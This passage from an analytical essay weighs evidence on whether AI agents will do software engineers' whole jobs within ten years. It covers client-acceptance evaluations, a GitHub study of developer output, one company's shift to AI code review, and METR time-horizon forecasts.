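Client acceptance is in some ways the right measure for open-ended work. In an early trial of their method, Mazeika and colleagues found that work could pass a detailed checklist even though no professional would hand it over, especially in design. A person who looks at the whole product notices that a video is dull or a page is confusing, even if the checklist doesn't cover it.

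But the evaluators only imagine being the client. At launch they spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, which is enough to notice a missing video but probably not a wrong figure deep in a spreadsheet. A client who used the happiness dashboard every week would eventually learn more about its quality. The test may also be too harsh, because many clients would ask for a correction where the evaluators could only reject the work. An agent whose product needs one small change to be acceptable scores the same as one that delivers an empty file.

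Acceptance is also difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened each product and inspected it, and adjusted its strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, as people had. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | People accepted | The AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

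The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but one project shows how it could misjudge quality. A client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, with realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and had no textures. Anyone who opened the model would have seen this, but AI judges are still poor at operating design software, as are the agents whose work they judge.

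This is an obstacle to faster progress. The agents that wrote the C compiler and ported Bun could check their work against tests, but an agent designing a bathroom has only another model's assessment, which is too favourable. Even a flawed critic is useful, though, since the Center for AI Safety reports that adding a second agent as critic improved results.

### General facts and one client's rules

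Domain knowledge, Jackson's K, includes two kinds of fact that these tests separate rather well. Some facts hold throughout a field. Any clinic has patients who need an interpreter, for example, and a developer can learn this from books or from having worked for other clinics. Other facts hold for one client, such as the physiotherapist at this clinic leaving at noon on Thursdays. Jackson's relation then becomes:

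S, K_field, K_client ⊢ R

The model has to get both kinds of fact right. Suppose a job depends on 15 facts about the field and five about the client. If a model gets each field fact right 99% of the time and each client fact right 50% of the time, it will get all 20 right in 0.99¹⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 2.7%, of jobs. If the brief lists the client's rules, and the model then gets those right 99% of the time too, the figure rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. These numbers are invented, and real facts are neither independent nor equally important. But the example shows how a model could look like an expert in a test that supplies the client's rules and still fail nearly every job where it has to find them.

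The evidence on general facts favours the models. GDPval's experts came from dozens of occupations, and by early 2026 they preferred the best model's work more than twice as often as the professional's. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of more than 6,000 text-based tasks suitable for language models. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually across a broad range of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few areas. We would expect much more uneven progress if models had to master each field's knowledge one at a time.

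Most GDPval tasks end in a document, and the Remote Labor Index excludes back-end systems, so neither shows whether a model could build software such as an insurer's claims system. The programmer of such a system has to turn knowledge of insurance into correct behaviour for thousands of unusual cases. Writing a good report about insurance claims is easier, because a human reader can overlook a gap that would make a program pay the wrong person.

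The best evidence on work that requires knowledge of one organisation comes from Epoch AI, which tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used tasks that Epoch does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The models had to gather context themselves and use tools. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the marking criteria on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and none reached the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

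These results don't isolate the effect of local knowledge, since the tasks also include design work that models do badly for other reasons. Meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean that 65% of the work was usable. Still, these models are among the newest available, and newer than any in the published GDPval and Remote Labor Index results above. They fell short on one small organisation's routine work, which suggests that GDPval's 74% is a poor guide to how a model would do as an employee.

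The sceptics' argument from domain knowledge is therefore much weaker for knowledge shared across a profession than for knowledge specific to one workplace. A freelancer with a new client doesn't know the workplace either, but can ask questions and learn from the client's feedback on a first draft. Agents in the Remote Labor Index couldn't ask questions, and GDPval likewise allowed only one attempt from fixed instructions.

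## A study of 100,000 GitHub developers: more code, few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share projects, as they took up successive generations of AI tools. With interactive agents, developers wrote 741% more lines of code and opened 65% more pull requests, but published only 20% more releases, the packaged versions that users install. The economists conclude that the work people still do between writing code and publishing it limits the gains. This fits the sceptics' view of where the difficulty lies, but it is weaker evidence about what later models will be able to do.

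### How the study works

Demirer and colleagues distinguish three generations of tools:

- Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. The people studied here subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, when it did nothing else.
- Interactive agents, such as Claude Code running on the developer's own computer, write and edit code while the developer supervises.
- Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex running remotely, take a task away and return with a pull request.

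Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied private data on who used Copilot and when. For the other tools, the researchers looked for traces in public projects, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts.

People often adopt a tool just as they are getting busy, so a before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with work they would have done anyway. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. The main results compare the two developers' changes in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

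As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. Developers who bought GitHub's paid plan or started using Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, also had a burst of activity. The increase faded to almost nothing for the paid plan and to 23% more commits (sets of related changes that a developer records together) for Docker. For interactive agents, the increase in commits was 109%, so such bursts can explain only a small part of it.

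### From lines of code to releases

The effects shrink as the unit of output gets larger:

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
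| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

The last column adds up the other three. Demirer and colleagues report rounded cumulative increases in commits of 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with autonomous agents added as well. The total increase is only 50% for projects and 30% for releases. However, the 30% leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. It is fairer to compare 30% more releases with 140% more commits, which is still a large gap.

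These are averages of each developer's percentage change, so they don't measure growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The 62% figure is probably closer to what a full-time professional would see.

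The figure for releases has further weaknesses. It covers only about 14,000 of the 121,000 people in the interactive-agent analysis, because a percentage change could be calculated only for developers who had published something in the 11 weeks before adoption. It therefore leaves out anyone who published a first program with an agent's help. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code users but barely changed among users of GitHub's interactive agent or Codex. That difference may reflect who chose each tool as much as the tools themselves.

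Counting releases can also hide progress. A team that publishes on the first of every month still publishes 12 releases a year even if each contains three times as many new features. Quartz (2026) points out that code may ship weeks or months after someone writes it, so part of the gap could be delay. The effect on releases did build up gradually. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry.

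The agents date from 2025. Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply among its first adopters when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that November, near the end of the period studied. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that better models, more than practice, drive the growing gains.

### New apps and their users

App stores show whether the extra software reaches users. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. After years of decline, new Android apps rose from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

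Total use of new apps did not rise with their number. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat for iPhone and Android apps and continued to decline for Chrome extensions. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers conclude that the additional apps are mostly not reaching users and have not given people a better choice of software.

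The second conclusion is too strong. The share of iPhone apps that got at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, so the number of such apps would still rise if new apps increased by more than 50%. The monthly number of new apps had at least doubled by April 2026. The dates don't match exactly, but more apps may now have a small audience than before, even though most have none.

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for flat usage. The new apps may be worse, perhaps because their makers skipped the testing and revision that turn a working program into one people want. Or they may be just as good but competing for the same limited attention. An expert analyst might have advised against building many of them, but an excellent app can also fail because nobody hears of it. Competition for attention matters less for a hospital's internal software, which doesn't have to compete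 in an app store.

### An elasticity of 0.25

The researchers explain the shrinking effects with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with further work. Developers combine lines of code into files, files into commits, and so on up to releases. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily the previous stage's output and the further work can replace each other. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code can replace very little of the checking, integrating and deciding that has to go with it.

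A simplified example shows how strong this is. Let x be the amount of AI-aided work and h the amount of human work, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

output = (0.5x⁻³ + 0.5h⁻³)^(−1/3)

| AI-aided work (x) | Human work (h) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 8.4 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 8.4 | 2 | 2.51 |

The 741% increase in lines of code corresponds to an x of 8.4, which raises output by 26%. Even unlimited code would add less than a tenth of a percentage point more. Doubling h as well doubles the result.

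The 26% is close to the measured increase in releases, but only by coincidence, because the researchers' own model has six stages and different weights. They chose the values that best fitted the autocomplete results, which gave the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75. If G is the factor by which output grows at one stage, growth at the next stage is:

G_next = (0.75G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once for each of the five later stages predicts 9.1% more releases, close to the measured 10.2%. Even with unlimited code, the formula predicts only 9.4% more releases, so under this model a tool that only writes code could not raise releases by more than that.

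But interactive agents raised them by 20%. The researchers suggest that such differences arise because agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. Autonomous agents also increased pull requests far more than the model predicts, presumably because they open pull requests themselves. So the ceiling rises when AI does some of the work in h, and the study contains signs that this had begun by 2025. The sceptics doubt that AI can take over the rest of h, and we can't tell whether they're right from an elasticity estimated using 2022 autocomplete tools.

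The ceiling also assumes that developers don't change how they divide their time. Suppose a developer in the simplified example spends half the day on each kind of work, and AI makes the first kind 8.4 times as fast. The developer could then spend only a sixth of the day on the first kind and the rest on the second, raising output to about 1.97 times its original level. That is close to the doubling that Brooks's formula gives when half the effort is accidental. The measured effects already include any time developers did shift, so the estimate of 0.25 may partly reflect teams that had not yet reorganised, as well as how much one kind of work depends on the other.

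Demirer expects some of these obstacles to ease. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that he blames workflows designed before AI and recommends smaller teams, with more people assigned to merging, releasing and maintaining software. He also thinks AI can speed up steps such as approvals when they don't require technical or institutional knowledge, though the sceptics base their case on the steps that do require it.

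### Deciding what to build and answering for it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the GitHub study in a broader argument, published in June 2026 as AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing the decision, and delivering the result, which includes testing, integration and maintenance. They call this a sandwich, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) considers the study's results a remarkably good match for it. The argument runs as follows:

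1. AI has already compressed the middle layer, so making it instant and perfect would change little.
2. Deciding what to build means weighing users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. When AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it too, so the decision no longer gives anyone an advantage. People then move on to harder decisions, and because software keeps getting more complex, they never run out.
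3. Delivery requires someone to answer for the result, and nobody can responsibly do that without understanding the code, the business and its surroundings.
4. If AI does become reliable enough to work unsupervised, society can still choose to hold people accountable through norms, laws and policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that better models alone won't automate the outer layers. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. As evidence, they cite an eightfold increase in lines of code but only a 30% increase in releases. The eightfold figure is for interactive agents alone, while the 30% figure also includes autocomplete. Releases rose 20% for interactive agents alone, which would have supported their argument better.

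The study shows that the outer layers limited output with the AI tools of 2022 to 2025. It can't show that they would do so however capable models became, because no model in the study could do the whole job. Narayanan and Kapoor say that limits on AI's capabilities are not why these layers have resisted it. But one reason they give for not shipping code that nobody fully understands is that today's AI is "so unreliable", which is a limit on its capabilities.

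Their point about competition explains why companies might keep paying people to make decisions, as long as people remain better than models at the next, harder decision. If a model could judge a hospital's needs better than an experienced analyst, a hospital that kept the analyst in charge would get worse software. Whether models will reach that level within ten years is the question in dispute, so we can't assume that people will remain better.

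Society decides who must be accountable for software, and that decision doesn't limit what models can do. A law could require a named engineer to approve every hospital system, even if models designed such systems better than any engineer. The need for accountability supports the sceptics' claim that experts will keep their jobs, but it is no evidence for their claim that models won't reach expert level within ten years. A person can also be responsible for work they didn't do. A clinic manager who buys an appointment system is responsible to patients for it without having read the code.

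An agent's ability still affects how much work it takes to be accountable for its code. The engineer Addy Osmani, in *Own the Outer Loop* (2026), asks for someone who can explain exactly what an agent changed, why it was safe, and what will happen if they are wrong. Meeting that standard takes hours if the agent makes a serious mistake every week, and perhaps minutes if it makes one every few years and documents its work well. It currently takes a lot of effort. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the developer Simon Willison, who is mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. from supervising agents.

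The evidence they collect on jobs favours the replacement version so far. Economists at the US Federal Reserve found that employment of programmers and similar workers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The estimate leaves out the self-employed. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, although companies may have reasons not to admit it. Cheaper software could even increase the demand for engineers. If each program takes half as much of their time and customers want three times as many programs, engineers will have 50% more work.

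### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to accountability when code arrives faster than people can read it. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The company put no limit on what developers could spend on the tools.

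The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. Part of that increase was a company-wide trend. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, so the size of the effect is uncertain. He and colleagues also consider the company a near-ideal case and its gains an upper bound.

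The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased more than routine maintenance. But the researchers couldn't measure how valuable the extra code was.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. The company's newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not explain the difference. METR's second trial suggested the opposite pattern, with AI helping less in younger and smaller projects, but its estimates were very uncertain.

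Code review changed more than anything else:

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers. These figures imply that about 1.7 times as many pull requests received written comments from a person, so the amount of careful reviewing per reviewer rose only slightly. The elasticity model assumes the same about human work. But roughly nine times as many pull requests went without any human review. Late in the period, the company also began letting software approve some changes automatically.

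So this company gave much of the delivery layer to AI within a year, though no law or professional body changed the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think poorly supervised agents are rare enough to make the news when something goes wrong, but a busy company can gradually reduce supervision without outsiders noticing.

The results don't show whether this was wise. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about level, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on failures customers experienced or on how hard the code will be to change in five years. If quality holds up, AI review will have taken over some of human reviewers' work, but otherwise the company will have more repairs to make later.

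He and colleagues also disagree somewhat with Demirer and colleagues about why gains grow over time. At this company, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, roughly doubling after nine months. Developers could have been learning, but productive developers also accumulate more use, and the models were improving in the same months. He and colleagues tested for a jump at each new model's release and found an equally large one in a month with no release, so they couldn't separate the effect of learning from that of better models. The answer matters for forecasts because a better model can reach every developer in a day, while each company has to learn new ways of working for itself.

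### Work that is hard to learn from

Even if nothing stops companies from handing over decisions, models still have to learn to make them well. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu gave a reason to expect this to be slow. He distinguished easy-to-learn tasks, where the link between action and result is clear and success is easy to measure, from hard-to-learn tasks, where the right action depends on many details of the situation and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. MIT Sloan's example of a hard-to-learn task is diagnosing a persistent cough. From existing estimates of AI's effect on individual tasks, Acemoglu calculated that it would raise US productivity by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years. He argued that even this could be too high, because the early evidence came from easy-to-learn tasks and some of the later effects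 would have to come from hard ones.

Acemoglu's forecast covers the whole economy and predates today's coding agents. His distinction is a theory about which tasks AI will learn slowly, and it has little direct evidence from software, but it fits the cases well. The agents that ported Bun could run tens of thousands of tests and see at once what had failed, while an agent that decides how a clinic should remind patients of their appointments has to wait to see whether patients turn up.

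It can take a long time to learn whether a design decision was right. Suppose patients miss 10% of appointments and a better design would reduce that to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the clinic would need about 3,200 appointments with each design. At 100 appointments a day, that would take 64 working days, and the clinic still wouldn't know why the decision was right or wrong.

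But the result can be measured, so it is possible to learn from the decision, though slowly. Human analysts face the same delay and may see only a few dozen projects through in a career. A model deployed in a thousand such clinics could collect data on the same number of appointments, 6,400, in about half an hour, if the clinics agreed to the experiment and shared the results. The results would show which design works better on average, but not whether this particular clinic's patients miss appointments because they forget or because the bus doesn't come.

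## Forecasts of when models will do the whole job

Slow feedback makes good design decisions hard to learn, but that alone doesn't establish whether models will need three years or thirty to learn them. Several forecasters have given dates, some based on personal impressions and others on extending a measured trend. The exact wording of each forecast matters because AI could write nearly all the code years before it does an engineer's whole job.

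### Welsh, Amodei and Karpathy

In "The End of Programming", a January 2023 essay in *Communications of the ACM*, Matt Welsh wrote that the conventional idea of writing a program was "headed for extinction". Welsh, a former computer science professor at Harvard, was then running a start-up that made AI tools for software teams. He expected trained models to replace most programs, not just help write them, so that people would teach a model to do a job instead of writing a program for it.

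Welsh's essay set no deadline for programs to disappear, but they show no sign of doing so. Agents now write a great deal of code, and it is ordinary code, like that of Carlini's compiler. Welsh was more accurate in predicting that people would write less code by hand. It is still unclear who will find out what the client needs.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some of his engineers had stopped writing code and now edited the model's work and did the things around it. He also said that models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end", which makes this a forecast about the whole job and not only about writing code.

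Amodei's period runs from July 2026 to January 2027, so about a month is left, and his prediction looks likely to fail. In November, METR found that human researchers at Anthropic still controlled the work and mostly used the models as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* When Epoch AI tried newer models on its own staff's tasks, none reached the standard it expects of an employee. Amodei said "might", so a miss wouldn't strictly prove him wrong, but it would be a reason to trust his next forecast less.

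Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a much longer estimate in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said it would take "about a decade" to work through the problems that keep agents from doing the work of an employee or intern, such as their inability to use computers well or remember what people tell them. That means he expects agents to succeed by about 2035, just within the ten years that sceptics consider too short, though sceptics often cite his estimate as support.

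### How METR measures a time horizon

Most forecasts with numbers start from METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives later results. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which in its simplest form is:

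p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The number k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

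The horizon has grown as follows:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on an enlarged set of tasks |

Lee (2026) collected the figures up to Opus 4.6 from METR in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last figure comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). That figure is second-hand, because Faisal (2026) took it from the news site The Information for *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

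METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suspected that it had been doubling faster since 2024. Forecasters now usually assume that it doubles about every four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months as METR's latest figure.

### From 16 hours to a working year

The number of doublings from 16 hours to a task of H hours is log₂(H/16). Starting from Mythos Preview in March 2026, this gives:

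| Length of task | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months, or May 2027 | 24 months, or March 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months, or July 2028 | 49 months, or April 2030 |

Going from 16 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.3 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace and nine at the slower one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six months after METR evaluated Mythos Preview, so the November result fits the faster pace better. But this is only a rough check, because the 16 hours was a lower bound and METR had changed the tasks in between.

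METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To find a model's limit, it needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, so even if the doubling time were known to be four months, uncertainty about the starting point could move the forecast dates by more than a year. The longer tasks in the November update should help, although the update's title suggests that measurement is still getting harder.

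Some doublings may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts doubt on growth rates that rely heavily on data from 2023 and 2024, when the leading models went from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks. It matters less for the pace since 2025, because difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time for longer tasks.

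Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes the more obvious complaint that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, and adds that real engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. The horizon can shrink steeply when a higher success rate is required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. Putting both numbers into the curve gives a k of about 0.58, which implies a 95% horizon of about 2 minutes. METR has too few very short tasks to test that figure, but clients would not hire an engineer who was reliable only on tasks that short.

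If the horizons at every success rate grow equally fast, requiring a higher success rate only delays the forecast date. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Requiring 80% would then add two doublings, or 8 to 14 months, to each date in the table. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher success rates.

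### If open-ended work is a hundred times harder

The main objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified, and a program scores the result. As Lee puts it, people at work often don't know which task needs doing, their goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. The tasks are scored automatically, so they need fewer value judgments. Nobody else acts on the problem while the agent is solving it, few tasks involve a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small, biased group of METR's peers, and concludes that the graph shows almost nothing of substance. That is a reasonable worry about work in clinics and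 warehouses, but it goes too far for well-specified programming, where models that do well on METR's tasks have also ported Bun and compiled Linux.

METR agrees that a model's time horizon doesn't show whether it can do a whole job. It says its human completion times resemble those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An established employee could be much faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do eight hours of that employee's work.

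If horizons on open-ended work are 100 times shorter than on METR's tasks but grow just as fast, every date comes 6.6 doublings later (log₂ 100). That is a delay of about 27 months if horizons double every four months, or 46 if they double every seven. A year-long open-ended project would then come within reach, at 50% success, in October 2030 at the faster rate or February 2034 at the slower one. Both dates fall within the sceptics' ten years. The date would fall after December 2036 only if each doubling took more than about nine and a half months. With these assumptions, a low starting point supports the sceptics' forecast only if growth on open-ended work is also slower or stops.

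The evidence on how fast models are improving at messy work is mixed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing conditions or unclear goals. Models did worse on the messier half of these tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. However, the tasks were fairly clean overall. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

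METR also compared different fields in a July 2025 study and found similar exponential trends. Horizons for operating a computer through the screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming and reasoning, but they were growing about as fast, as in the hypothetical case above. Horizons for self-driving cars grew much more slowly, so a common growth rate isn't guaranteed either.

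The November update added tasks that need judgment, which are closer to the work the sceptics discuss. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, one task asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test means working out what METR needs to know and doesn't yet know how to measure, which is a lot like eliciting a requirement. The zero result counts against the models, but it doesn't show how fast they are improving, and results from the next few generations will be more informative.

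Another METR measure, the expenditure horizon, covers work with a clear goal and no prescribed method. It is the budget at which a person and an agent produce the same improvement. Agents are better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* describes a trial based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed, much of it on ideas that fail. Six models, allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

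GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress in that trial, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The ability therefore appeared within about a year, but progress soon stalled as budgets grew. This is a reason to doubt that an agent able to do a good day's research can do a good year's research by running for longer. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

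### OpenAI's and Google's real tasks

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed on their researchers' everyday work, and Naam uses these figures to challenge the extrapolations. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths predicted from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, so OpenAI's gap would be larger without that adjustment.

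A gap of 33 to 41 times is about five doublings, less than the hundredfold gap assumed above. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. If that continues, the gap will keep widening.

OpenAI's own figures allow a partial check. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at these modest success rates had more than doubled in seven months.

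We can go a little further by drawing METR's curve through the two points for each month, counting the shorter tasks as 2.8 hours and the longer ones as 5.7:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The optimists and Naam can both find support in the same data. Agents became much more likely to complete a long task occasionally, but not much more reliable on short ones. If the 80% horizon doubled every 19 months, it wouldn't reach a working month until about 2041, well past the sceptics' ten years, but if it doubled every five months, it would get there in less than four years.

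The 19-month figure is sensitive to small errors, though. The 80% horizon is far below the task lengths OpenAI reported. Rounding could easily shift the results for the longer tasks by half a percentage point, which would change the doubling time to about nine months or remove the growth altogether. The same shifts hardly affect the 50% figure. Seven months is also a short period.

The choice of tasks may have changed too. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate, which would make progress look faster than it was. Researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder jobs, which would make it look slower. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents completing 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training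 but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### The laboratories' measures of themselves

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. By Anthropic's definition, this can include work that people supervise, so the figure doesn't measure how much work Claude does without them. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the rise comes from a change in Claude's ability and how much from a change in how staff organise their projects.

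METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and published its findings in November. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most thorough outside check on any laboratory's claims so far. According to the Indian Express, the main result is that scores on Anthropic's internal index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with AI.

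If the staff were right, a twelvefold gain in personal productivity came with at most a doubling in the pace of progress. Much of the gap could come from the same bottlenecks as in the GitHub study, such as waiting for experiments to run. Exaggeration probably explains some of it. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report as very weak evidence, partly because people judge such things badly, as METR's trials with maintainers showed.

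Readers can't check the conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the published assessment, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but it said much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

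OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour jobs at the time of the announcement. That rate is compatible with OpenAI's claim only because an intern is allowed to need help and works on tasks that someone else has already defined.

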